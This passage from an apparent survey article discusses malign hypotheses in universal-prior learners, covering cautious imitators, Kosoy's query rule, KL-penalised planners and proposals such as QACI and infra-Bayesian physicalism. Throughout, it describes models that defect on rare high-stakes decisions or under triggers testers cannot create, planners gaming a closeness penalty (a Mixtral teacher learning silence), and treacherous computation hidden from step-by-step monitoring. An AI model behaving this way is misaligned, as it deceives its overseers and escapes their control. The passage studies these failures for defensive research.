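If the ratings come from the true model, the reciprocal of that model's weight does not rise on average. It starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until then, the true model stays in the leading group. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the probability that the true model never leaves the group is at least 99 per cent. If all the models are deterministic, it is certain to stay, because its weight never falls.

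The theorem on queries limits how often the imitator asks over its whole lifetime. If θ is the probability of a query at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

Queries can continue forever even if the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million proposals and 20,000 after a hundred million. The share of proposals that need a query would still keep shrinking.

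According to the theorem on unlikely events, as the probability of an event if the engineer made every decision approaches zero, so does its probability under the imitator, provided the true model stays in the leading group. The theorem also assumes what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This assumption would fail if the grid's repair crews double-checked the learner's approvals but not the engineer's. Kosoy has pointed out that a person's action and the same action by an AI are never physically identical, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

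The imitator can make an event somewhat more likely than the engineer would, because the engineer also acts when asked. Suppose the engineer approves a certain bad proposal 1 per cent of the time, and a rival model assigns this a probability of 51 per cent. The imitator approves the proposal unaided 1 per cent of the time, rejects it 49 per cent of the time, and asks the engineer the other 50 per cent. The engineer approves it in 1 per cent of those cases, which raises the total chance of approval to 1.5 per cent. Increases like this can multiply over many decisions, so the proof needs the theorem on queries to limit them.

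Both limits are extremely loose. With w at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, the sum of cubes for a learner that only approves or rejects could be as high as 4.8 × 10^19. That would allow a query on every proposal for two thousand trillion years at the engineer's pace of 1,700 proposals a month. Over 100,000 proposals, the limit on an unlikely event falls below 100 per cent only if the event's probability under the engineer is below roughly 10^(−3,400,000,000). The theorem therefore gives the grid almost no protection against things the engineer would do once in a million times, although it does protect against things the engineer would never do.

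The travel agent's imitator made 487 queries, far fewer than its guarantee allowed. If its models started with equal weights, the limit was about 2 × 10^50. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the limit's dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

### Christiano's hard case

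Christiano doubted that a better proof could help enough. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which announced the imitator, he described a case where any safe learner has to ask the human very often.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of the engineer, one true and 999 bad, and 1,000 risky proposals. On every proposal, 999 models agree and one differs. On 999 of the proposals, the one that differs is a bad model, so the disagreement is a false alarm. On the remaining proposal, it is the true model, and all the bad models give the same catastrophic answer. A learner that follows the majority does well until it reaches that proposal. Since the learner can't tell a true alarm from a false one, it has to ask every time, and each false alarm rules out only one bad model. If the catastrophic proposal is equally likely to come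 at any point, the learner needs about 500 queries on average. With N models it needs about N/2, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's weight.

Christiano thought w was probably less than 2^(−10^14). Copies of the discussion that have lost their superscripts give the exponent as 1014. The intended number is more likely 10^14, since 1,014 would be oddly exact for a rough guess, and a number near 10^14 would suit a model that describes a person in great detail. The conclusion is the same either way, because even 2^1014 is about 10^305 queries.

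Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow this fast, but called the case "preposterous" as a description of ordinary learning. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that outweigh the true one would have predicted some other text. As long as observations keep removing a large fraction of the rivals, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. He thought this might stop once the only serious rivals left were models that could predict perfectly but chose when to err. After that, the number of queries would depend on those models' weight relative to the true model's.

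The logarithm of 1/w can still be large. If w is 2^(−10^14), the learner needs 10^14 halvings, and each approval or rejection provides at most one, so most of the evidence would have to come from richer records of human behaviour than the engineer's ratings. In the 1,000-bit example, the intended model needs only about 1,000 halvings, which the existing ratings could easily provide.

### Kosoy's rule

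Kosoy replied with a rule that separates the two phases. The designers must supply a lower bound δ on the true hypothesis's prior weight and an upper bound ε on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses. ε/δ is the malign-to-true ratio. The simple form of the rule also assumes that every hypothesis is deterministic and that there are only two possible answers.

The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. For each proposal, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict approval, and does the same for rejection. It acts on an answer if that answer's total is larger by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other answer. Otherwise it asks the human.

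Malign hypotheses alone can't give an answer a lead of more than ε. If the learner deleted them all, that answer would still be ahead, so the learner acts only when a learner without malign hypotheses would have done the same.

Each query removes every hypothesis on the losing side. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each one removes about half of the weight. This takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. By then the surviving weight is about ε, and since each hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, only about ε/δ of them can be left. Each further query removes at least one. The total is therefore about

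log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

In the grid example, let δ be 2^(−1000) and ε be 2^(−990). The reasoners' program predicts approval with a weight of 2^(−990), which does not lead the intended model by more than ε, so the learner asks the engineer. The engineer rejects the software, which eliminates the malign hypothesis. The learner should need at most about 990 + 1,024 queries over its whole life. If ε is 2^(−900) instead, the ratio ε/δ is 2^100, and the same formula gives about 10^30 queries.

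| Malign-to-true ratio | Queries | Time at 1,700 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2^3, or 8 | 1,005 | 18 days |
| 2^10, or about 1,000 | 2,014 | 5 weeks |
| 2^20, or about a million | 1 million | 51 years |
| 2^30, or about a billion | 1 billion | 53,000 years |
| 2^100 | 10^30 | 6 × 10^25 years |

Fifty thousand engineers might just be able to answer a billion queries in a year, but no workforce could answer 10^30. Christiano accepted that Kosoy had settled the number of queries for deterministic humans, but he gave "significant probability" to a ratio of 2^100 (about 10^30) or more, because a model might be a trillion bits long and 100 bits is a tiny part of that.

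The ratio also makes it hard to leave a margin for the designers' own errors. The learner may discard the true hypothesis if they set δ too high, and malign hypotheses can win a vote if they set ε too low. Lowering δ or raising ε by ten bits as a precaution multiplies the second part of the count by about 1,000.

Kosoy's rule also assumes that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, which she said needed a formal justification. The computer-file hypothesis contains no reasoners, yet it predicts approval of the control software. If its weight exceeds that of its rivals by more than ε, the learner installs the software without asking the human. The designers would also have to count such dangerous accidents in ε. Kosoy noted another gap, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

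### Whether defections would come one at a time

A query about a proposal removes every hypothesis that defected on it, so the number of queries is largest when malign hypotheses each defect on a different proposal. Removing a single malign program takes only one query, even if the program has 2^100 times the weight of the truth.

Christiano answered that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, there are about 2^100 malign programs no longer than the intended model, because one can add 100 arbitrary bits to the short program. Cohen agreed. But if the added bits do nothing, all of these programs defect on the same proposal, and one query removes them all. Removing them takes more queries only if the added bits change when the programs defect.

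Cohen thought many malign reasoners would defect at the same moments, since some decisions matter far more than others. Spreading the defections out would wear down the humans who answer the queries, but the reasoners who went first would gain nothing. He compared them to front-line soldiers who face certain death so that those behind them can win. Christiano pointed out that a competent reasoner won't defect at a popular moment if a query is almost certain then. If the designers can make a billion queries and there are two billion malign hypotheses, some of the two billion best opportunities must have at most an even chance of a query. A reasoner that defected at one of these would on average do at least half the harm possible at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

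Cohen replied that the learner looks at the forecasts before deciding whether to ask, so a defection itself triggers a query. This holds for a learner that always asks when its rule requires it. Christiano's argument applies once the designers run out of time or patience, as they certainly would with a ratio of 2^100.

Hubinger raised the possibility that malign hypotheses might cooperate, all imitating the true model perfectly until the true model drops out of the leading group, then defecting at once. If α is low enough, the true model never drops out, so this helps them only if designers set α too high. Designers might be tempted to, because raising α is the obvious way to reduce the number of queries.

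### Demonstrators who are partly random

If the engineer's answers are partly random, reasoners can bias their forecasts slightly instead of making one false forecast. Christiano expected Kosoy's result to extend to this case with about ε²/δ² queries. If ε/δ were 1,000, that would require about a million queries, or 51 years of the engineer's work, compared with five weeks in the deterministic case.

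Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy. A deterministic hypothesis is either right or wrong about a rating, so if it eventually stops making errors, it makes only finitely many. Probabilities of error, however, can approach zero and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... His own imitator handles random demonstrators, but with the very loose limits described above.

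### Running more than one hypothesis

A learner can notice that two hypotheses disagree only if it runs both. Christiano objected that training a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. If a learner had to run enough hypotheses to be sure of including the true one, each decision could require ε/δ times as much computation, which would be a heavy burden if the ratio were 1,000 and impossible if it were 2^100.

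Kosoy thought that a good algorithm could consider several plausible hypotheses at once, because the reasoners in a malign hypothesis are themselves aware of at least two, their own universe and the one they are attacking. Christiano answered that those reasoners only have to think about a short list, whereas the learner has to search widely enough to find the true hypothesis.

Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. She also suggested training a second network to give the opposite forecast, then comparing how easily the two networks learned. But Hubinger says there is strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike, and that larger ones may do so even more. If a hundred networks had all learned the same malign hypothesis, they would agree on the control software, and the system would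 not query the human.

Kosoy also proposed training a network on artificial environments to judge when to ask the human. The network would receive a small reward for an accurate forecast, nothing for a query, and a large penalty for giving some outcome far too high a probability. Testing it in n environments, each for as long as the network would be used, could reduce the chance of failure to about one in n. Hubinger objected that the network might defect only under a condition that testers can't create, such as seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had factored. Kosoy replied that the network could not distinguish training from use if both drew their environments from the same prior. Hubinger doubted that this could hold for any competitive system, because ordinary internet text reveals the date and much else about the system's situation.

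### When asking does not help

Kosoy assumed that a query never makes a safe situation unsafe, but said this assumption could be questioned. If a storm is bringing down power lines, waiting for the engineer may be the most dangerous choice. Christiano was especially concerned that many well-behaved systems might all stop at once. If one hundred regional grids used the same learner, they would send their queries on the same night, perhaps to the same few experts. Reasoners who wanted a blackout could disagree on purpose at such a moment, sacrificing one hypothesis to cause a harmful delay.

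A query also reveals only what the engineer thinks. If the engineer can't see a flaw in the new software, all the leading models can predict that the engineer will approve it, in which case the learner installs it without asking.

Kosoy's formula for the number of queries assumes that each query rules something out. That assumption fails for a learner that infers the engineer's values, because no answer can distinguish the intended model from the muman hypothesis. If the learner asks only when forecasts differ, it never asks about these two, and if it asks whenever their values recommend different actions, it must keep asking forever.

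### Staying close to an imitator

The imitator can't do better than its demonstrator. A designer might therefore let a planner look for better actions but penalise it for straying from a predictor's forecast of human behaviour. Developers commonly train language models this way, rewarding useful output while keeping the model close to the version that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail if the predictor is a Bayesian imitator.

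The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the planner to the predictor. It measures how much evidence, on average, the planner's actions give an observer that the predictor did not choose them. Suppose the engineer would never approve untested control software, but the predictor gives approval a probability of one in 1,000. A planner that always approves the software incurs a penalty of only log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, even though its divergence from the real engineer is infinite.

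Training makes a predictor assign high probability to the engineer's behaviour, but the predictor may still assign some probability to actions the engineer would never take.

A universal prior is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. It includes programs with a hard-coded switch, which imitate the engineer until some unprecedented event and then pursue the planner's goal. A learner that only predicts can safely ignore such a program, because the switch makes it longer. A 17-bit switch, for example, adds a penalty of about 17 bits. But a planner can wait for the event and then behave as the program does.

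Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove a general version of this. The penalty for a nearly optimal plan is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the goal, the unprecedented event and a number that sets how close to optimal the plan must be, plus a small constant. More training data can raise this limit only by using up simple events that have not yet happened, and the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. The result involves no simulated reasoners, since the planner itself exploits the wide range of possibilities that the predictor keeps open.

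They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. The planner played a teacher and was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. It also had to stay close to another copy of Mixtral, with the penalty for departing from it limited to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the larger limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came at the start, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With the smaller limit, the teacher was silent less consistently.

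A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the predictor expects in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly does not reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the original Mixtral to the trained teacher 85 per cent of the time with the smaller limit and 89 per cent with the larger one.

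The experiment supports the claim that a planner can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not confirm another step in the theory, that the best plans are simple because they are the best. A silent teacher is also very different from a planner that seizes control.

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns it. If the true model is in the leading group, these probabilities never exceed the engineer's own, so a planner that stays within the penalty limit is at least as close to the real engineer as it is to the imitator. In that case, any action the engineer would never take carries an infinite penalty. If every available action is too far from the imitator, the planner has to stop and ask.

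This protects against software the engineer would certainly reject. But if the engineer would approve a piece of software one time in 1,000, a planner with a limit of 10 bits can still make the approval certain, even if it measures its penalty from a perfect copy of the engineer. The remedy also has the same practical problem as the imitator, since nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a step towards one. They are reluctant to rely on such a set where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

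### Making the demonstrator more capable

Designers could try to improve the demonstrator instead of letting a planner go beyond the demonstrator. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, working with Abram Demski, proposed a scheme for this called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. A trusted person, the principal, works with an AI advisor that is only slightly more capable. Strict rules determine which advice the principal may use, so that on average the advice can't do harm. The designers then train an imitator on the pair's decisions. The imitator becomes the principal in the next round, with a more capable advisor. The scheme relies on Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe.

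One of Wyeth's examples shows how a principal might use advice from an advisor it doesn't trust. The principal can take $6 or a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten scrambled numbers at random and pays $10 if a certain digit of the unscrambled number is 1. The principal can't unscramble the numbers, but the advisor may be able to. If the advisor unscrambles seven of them and all seven win, the gamble is worth at least $7 and the principal should take it. If the advisor unscrambles only five winners, the principal should fear that the advisor is hiding five losers, which would make the gamble worth only $5. But if the principal can show that the other five are too hard for the advisor to unscramble, the advisor can't have withheld them because they lose. About half of them should win, so the gamble is worth $7.50.

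This scheme assumes the worst wherever an adversary could have made a choice, as the imitator does when it uses the lowest probability. It requires a reliable limit on what the advisor can compute. Wyeth later doubted that the scheme was workable, partly because a language model can do an enormous amount of computation during training and store the results. Before that, he had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 25 per cent if people did everything right.

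Critics also doubted that an imitator could copy how a person learns over weeks and months, as opposed to what the person already knows. Wyeth expected better imitation algorithms to do this. Even if they do, each round still needs queries to keep the imitator free of successful malign hypotheses. An engineer can answer these queries in the first round. In later rounds, the demonstrator is itself an imitator working with an advisor, and a hypothesis that defected undetected in an earlier round may influence the answers.

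## Changing the prior or what the learner infers

Even after the hypotheses that are easy to rule out are gone, Kosoy's rule needs about ε/δ queries, so it is practical only if malign hypotheses start with little more weight than the true one. Designers could try to arrange this before the learner receives any data. The reasoners' advantages come from a short bridge rule, knowing which prior their target uses, and concentrating on important decisions. A different prior might remove some of these advantages.

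Kosoy at first saw less need for this. In the comments on Michael Cohen's announcement of the cautious imitator, she argued that a malign hypothesis would have a large lead only if it gave a much shorter account of our laws of physics. In that case, people would almost certainly be living in a malign simulation and would have bigger problems than AI. She later withdrew the argument because, as her story of the Holy One illustrates, a malign hypothesis can have a much shorter bridge rule even if it leaves the laws unexplained.

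### A separate budget for the bridge rule

Kosoy then sketched a prior with two parts. It generates a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives large values, such as one proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is slightly more than zero.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table.
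4. Run the program's output through the automaton, and treat the result as the learner's data.

The laws of nature should be short to state but may take an immense amount of computation to run. A bridge rule should take little computation but may be long, because it has to specify one desk and one keyboard. An ordinary universal prior penalizes length equally in both. In the two-part prior, every hypothesis comes with a large automaton, so Kosoy expected the reasoners to gain nothing from a short channel. She hoped for a theorem showing that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs as α approaches zero.

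Christiano had once considered a very similar prior and found a problem with "giant" universes. A short program can run all other programs side by side. If the prior doesn't penalize complicated bridge rules, a hypothesis can use that program as its physics and use the bridge rule to pick out whichever computation prints the engineer's ratings. The preference for simple physics would then have no effect.

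Kosoy replied that the bridge rule isn't free, because it doesn't come from a simplicity prior. To pick out the output of one n-bit program, the automaton needs roughly n particular states or more. In a random automaton with m states, where m is much larger than n, there are about m^n ways to assign states to these roles. Each of the n states has two table entries, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, and each entry is right with probability 1/m. The chance that the automaton contains the required part is therefore about

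m^n × m^(−2n) = m^(−n).

If m is 1,000 and n is 100, that chance is about 1 in 10^300. The chance of drawing the 100-bit program directly as the physics is about 1 in 10^30, so the giant universe is a far less probable explanation.

This answers Christiano's objection, but the same calculation casts doubt on the proposal. A bridge rule that finds the engineer's keyboard also needs particular states, and each one adds log₂ m bits. Suppose it needs 40 more states than a rule that reads a channel the reasoners have prepared. With m at 1,000, the intended model is again at a disadvantage of about 400 bits. The proposal works only if very many different automata can find the keyboard, and Kosoy did not show that they can.

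Christiano also worried that a universal prior is predictably bad in other ways besides bridge rules. It omits the anthropic update, its programming language is arbitrary, and it doesn't account for logical facts that the reasoners could learn as they evolve. He feared that attackers would exploit any flaw the designers failed to correct. Kosoy thought most such flaws were harmless, because if a prior is biased towards a certain kind of universe, the attackers it favours will have evolved in such universes and will probably share the bias. They will then aim at other universes of that kind, so they will be worse at predicting ours.

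That may hold for attackers who trust their own sense of what is simple. But Christiano's reasoners look for people whose prior favours the reasoners' universe, even if those people live in a very different one.

### Hypotheses without a bridge rule

Designers could also try to do without bridge rules. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) criticises ideal learners whose hypotheses describe only the learner's own inputs and actions. Such a learner initially considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, since both take about as many bits to locate. It also gives too much weight to events that are simple from its own point of view. For example, "every pixel goes black" is a short description, so the learner takes seriously the possibility that the laws of physics change when someone throws a towel over its camera.

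A physicalist hypothesis describes the world without singling out the learner. It consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and program outputs. The learner is uncertain about the outputs because it can't run every program. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running, and the learner locates itself by finding the inputs on which its own code runs.

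Roughly, a universe runs a program if physical facts depend on the program's output. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1, and a switch in the grid is open with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1 and 0.2 if it prints 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the universe then runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the switch and everything else behaved the same in both cases, the minimum would be zero. The transform never establishes that a program is not running, because a closer look at the world might reveal a process that depends on the program's output.

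This method doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Somebody who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't usefully ask whether the world depends on the answer. Infra-Bayesian learners therefore use sets of probability distributions without assigning odds within a set, and choose actions by their worst expected result across the set.

Even if the hypotheses contain no bridge rules, the learner's goal may require one. For example, to count the homes supplied with power, a learner needs a rule for identifying homes from arrangements of particles. Attackers could imprint a copy of our world on some easily described feature of theirs, so that a shorter rule identifies "homes" there. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by assigning value to the computations a universe runs, such as a person's experiences, instead of to its physical states.

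Researchers disagree about whether this defeats malign hypotheses. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would by itself bring the true hypothesis within the 30 bits that safeguards need. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could then explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not. Christiano replied that any approach that judges policies by their consequences seemed fine to him, and that he might not have understood what physicalism changed.

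The answer to Kosoy's question depends on unknown numbers, because the reasoners can still choose their targets by influence. Without B and C, the true hypothesis has length U and the malign one has length V + T + log₂ N. If the two universes take the same number of bits, the malign hypothesis is now longer. But suppose our universe takes 300 bits and the reasoners' takes 130. Adding 7 bits for the chance that they try and 40 for choosing among a trillion worlds worth influencing brings the malign hypothesis to 177 bits, which is still 123 bits shorter than the true one.

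Kosoy suspects that some theorem guarantees that an AI and its user would reach the same beliefs if both reasoned as physicalists, but she has not stated it exactly or proved it. People may not reason this way. Kosoy also suggests that ordinary learners can acquire physicalism indirectly, by finding a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. That might make things worse, since the agent would have its own goals.

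One commenter doubted that programmers would control an AI's hypotheses so precisely, because human genes don't seem to specify one form of bridge rule over another, and whatever people use instead emerges from learning. Kosoy answered that programmers do have control, because they write specific code that works well for some hypotheses and badly for others.

Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is that a physicalist agent is restricted in what it can value. The bridge transform can't rule out that more programs are running, so the agent's losses must never rise when the universe runs more of them. For example, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both its best, though ties are allowed. More generally, the agent can't consider any world worse than nothing, or think that adding a separate world full of misery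 makes things worse.

Many people disagree with that, perhaps including the engineer. If so, a learner restricted in this way couldn't represent the engineer's values correctly, whatever the engineer said. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people should accept the odd conclusion. One easy repair removes the restriction but disrupts how the agent's beliefs improve as its picture of the world becomes more detailed. A year after publication, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", and reported little progress on the theory's open problems.

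### Hiding the reference machine

The anthropic update depends on the reasoners knowing which reference machine their target uses. Xu suggests using very precise historical data to choose the machine, so that predicting the choice would require simulating that history exactly. A civilisation that cannot tell which users have a prior that favours it cannot save bits by ignoring the other users.

Xu notes two assumptions: exact simulation is difficult in every universe that matters, and civilisations cannot pool their influence by acausal trade. The first looks doubtful for the grid learner, because reasoners who can reproduce the engineer's ratings have already simulated the region in great detail. If the designers choose the machine by the last digits of some old voltage readings, that simulation may contain them.

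Even a perfectly hidden choice of machine gives limited protection. If the designers pick one of 1,000 machines at random and at least one of them favours the reasoners, the reasoners lose at most about 10 bits by not knowing which was picked. To remove the 30 bits at the top of Xu's range for the anthropic update, the designers would need about a billion machines, and the intended model would have to be reasonably short on nearly all of them. Even then, the reasoners would keep any advantage from their bridge rule and from choosing important decisions.

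Designers might instead exclude simulations directly. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field called metacosmology to work out the kind of theory that the Holy One develops in her story. This knowledge might help designers build an "atheist prior", a prior without simulation hypotheses, though she thinks that could be very difficult. The research is also dangerous, because people who understood possible simulators well would be easier for those simulators to blackmail. Kosoy says that researchers would have to commit in advance to refusing blackmail.

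### Noticing what simulated rivals notice

Christiano wanted the learner to be epistemically competitive, meaning that it draws any useful conclusion an agent inside one of its hypotheses could draw. He preferred this to relying on finding every flaw in the prior beforehand. If agents inside a hypothesis notice that certain decisions matter more and simulate only those, the learner should infer this too and give correspondingly more weight to facing such a decision.

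This would remove the reasoners' advantage at its source. Suppose the learner gives the intended model the same A + W bits that the reasoners save by the anthropic update and importance weighting, and gives none to the reasoners' universe. The effective lengths are then

intended model: U + B − A − W = log₂ N
malign hypothesis: V + C + T + log₂ N.

The malign hypothesis is now longer by V + C + T, whatever those numbers are. In effect, the designers have built the direct sampler into the prior, so no program needs bits to define importance. If V + C + T is 20 to 30 bits, which is Christiano's low guess, the intended model would have at least a million times the weight of the malign hypothesis. A muman hypothesis that relies on the same reasoners would also lose its lead, which no number of ratings could remove.

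The learner could also miss a few of its rivals' insights, as long as those insights were worth fewer than V + C + T bits in total. That margin is comfortable if V + C + T is 135 bits, as Xu's main estimate implies, but narrow under Christiano's figures.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to write such a learner, which would have to judge importance as well as an entire civilisation could. Kosoy hoped for a principle of transitivity, under which a learner that finds a hypothesis should also find any hypothesis that the reasoners in it find. She didn't know how to prove this but thought it plausible. Christiano regarded competitiveness as a sensible first defence because he expected designers without it to be in trouble for other reasons.

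### Taking the prior from people

In 2020 Christiano proposed learning the prior from human judgement, an idea later called imitative generalisation. People do not find it plausible that beings in another universe choose an engineer's ratings, even if a short program can encode that hypothesis. A system that used their sense of plausibility might therefore never favour such a hypothesis.

As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the idea, the system searches for a background model z, which could be a few pages of text about how to make the predictions. For the grid, z might record that the engineer distrusts irreversible changes and became more cautious after the blackout. One version chooses the z that maximises

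log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where the xᵢ are the past proposals and the yᵢ are the engineer's ratings. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the background model as a whole. The other probabilities are the person's forecasts of the ratings, assuming z is true. People can't make all these judgements themselves, so networks learn to imitate them from random samples.

Suppose people assign a probability of one in 1,000 to a realistic account of the engineer and one in a billion to an account in which distant beings choose the ratings. If both accounts predict the past ratings equally well, the realistic one remains a million times as probable. People can apply the same judgement to a human.

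Once the system has chosen z, people use it to forecast the ratings of a random sample of new proposals, and another network imitates their forecasts on the rest. The network then only has to make forecasts for proposals similar to the ones people have already assessed. But a random sample may miss a decision that occurs once. If there are 100,000 new proposals and people assess 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes the control software is 1 per cent. The designers would have to pick out such decisions and have people assess them directly.

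The method relies on the strong assumptions that people can use z to make forecasts and can judge how plausible the whole of z is. The second task is harder when z is long. A person may need only a few relevant pages to forecast one rating, but if one page out of 10,000 contains a false account of the control software, somebody who reads 100 pages at random has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A powerful search for accounts that people find plausible might also return one that is persuasive but wrong.

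People's priors may also be less reassuring than the example suggests. Matolcsi thought he was probably in a short simulation, so a system that learned its prior from him might give considerable weight to the possibility of simulators.

A background model that people can read may also contain much less knowledge than an ordinary network. Christiano first imagined that z could be as large as a library, with another model answering questions about it, arguing both sides in a debate, or breaking it into simpler parts. About a year later he had moved away from this and thought z would have to reflect the ordinary network's structure. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that z would probably be a network's weights, the numbers set by training. People would then have to judge the plausibility of millions of numbers or more, or rely on tools that interpret them. Beth Barnes,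 who helped develop the idea, said nobody had a version in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

Abram Demski has proposed that people give feedback on how a system reasons as well as on its answers. The engineer could then object to a forecast because it rests on guesses about distant simulators, even if the forecast looks normal. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* described one way this could work. The AI would learn to recognise when arguments about simulations were leading it to revise its whole picture of the world, and would disfavour such revisions. If the same line of thought also had some merit, the AI would stop and ask a person, and use the answer to refine its idea of what to avoid.

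This requires that people can follow the reasoning and recognise what is wrong with it. Kosoy thought such training was conceivable but not trivial. She also objected that an AI that stops at every slight conflict will stop constantly, while one that tolerates slight conflicts will let malign hypotheses win, because they start with much higher probability. Feedback on the learner's own reasoning may also miss what happens inside a hypothesis it runs. In discussing limits on running time, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* warns that a treacherous computation could be spread thinly over the whole time a system is in use. Someone checking the steps one at a time might then see nothing wrong with any of them.

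### Searching the world for a person's answers

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) is a proposal for defining an AI's goal by what a person would answer. It resembles Christiano's 2012 definition but searches for a computer file instead of a model of a brain. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

In the grid case, the engineer would save a file with distinctive contents and later save a reply. The definition specifies a calculation that searches every possible universe for the file, replaces its contents with a new question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions, and works out what reply would follow. The reply is a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI has to estimate the combined result over all universes, without running the calculation, and choose an action with a high score.

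A simplicity prior weights both the starting states of universes and the pairs of programs that find the file and replace its contents. The choice of programs acts as a bridge rule, so reasoners could try to plant the file where a short program would find it.

Leake and Persson include several safeguards. If the same file appears at several moments in one universe, the definition uses the moments given the most weight by its distribution over times. This is meant to favour the original over later copies by attackers. A moment's weight also falls with the square of the number of steps before it, so a copy that appears after a million times as many steps as the original loses about 40 bits. Slow search programs lose weight too. Large files of observations help to identify the right world, and each reply must include a code computed from the reply and the question, so a random string is unlikely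 to pass as an answer.

These measures work best against attackers in our own universe. The rule about copies compares moments only within a single universe. In a universe run by simulated reasoners, the engineer's original file doesn't exist, so the planted copy may be the only one. The code doesn't stop these reasoners either, because anyone who knows the question and can do the computation can produce a valid code for any reply. The prior still weighs their universe against ours by simplicity, and the penalty for lateness matters only if they need far more steps than our history took.

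If hijacked universes had 99.9 per cent of the weight and the AI averaged the scores, the attackers would determine almost all of its goal. Leake and Persson considered replacing the average with a form of bargaining that makes threats less effective, but an attacker with most of the weight doesn't need threats. They also wondered whether the AI could score whole futures instead of actions, which might lead it to discount hijacked simulations because it can steer so little in them. They didn't know how to do this or whether it would help much.
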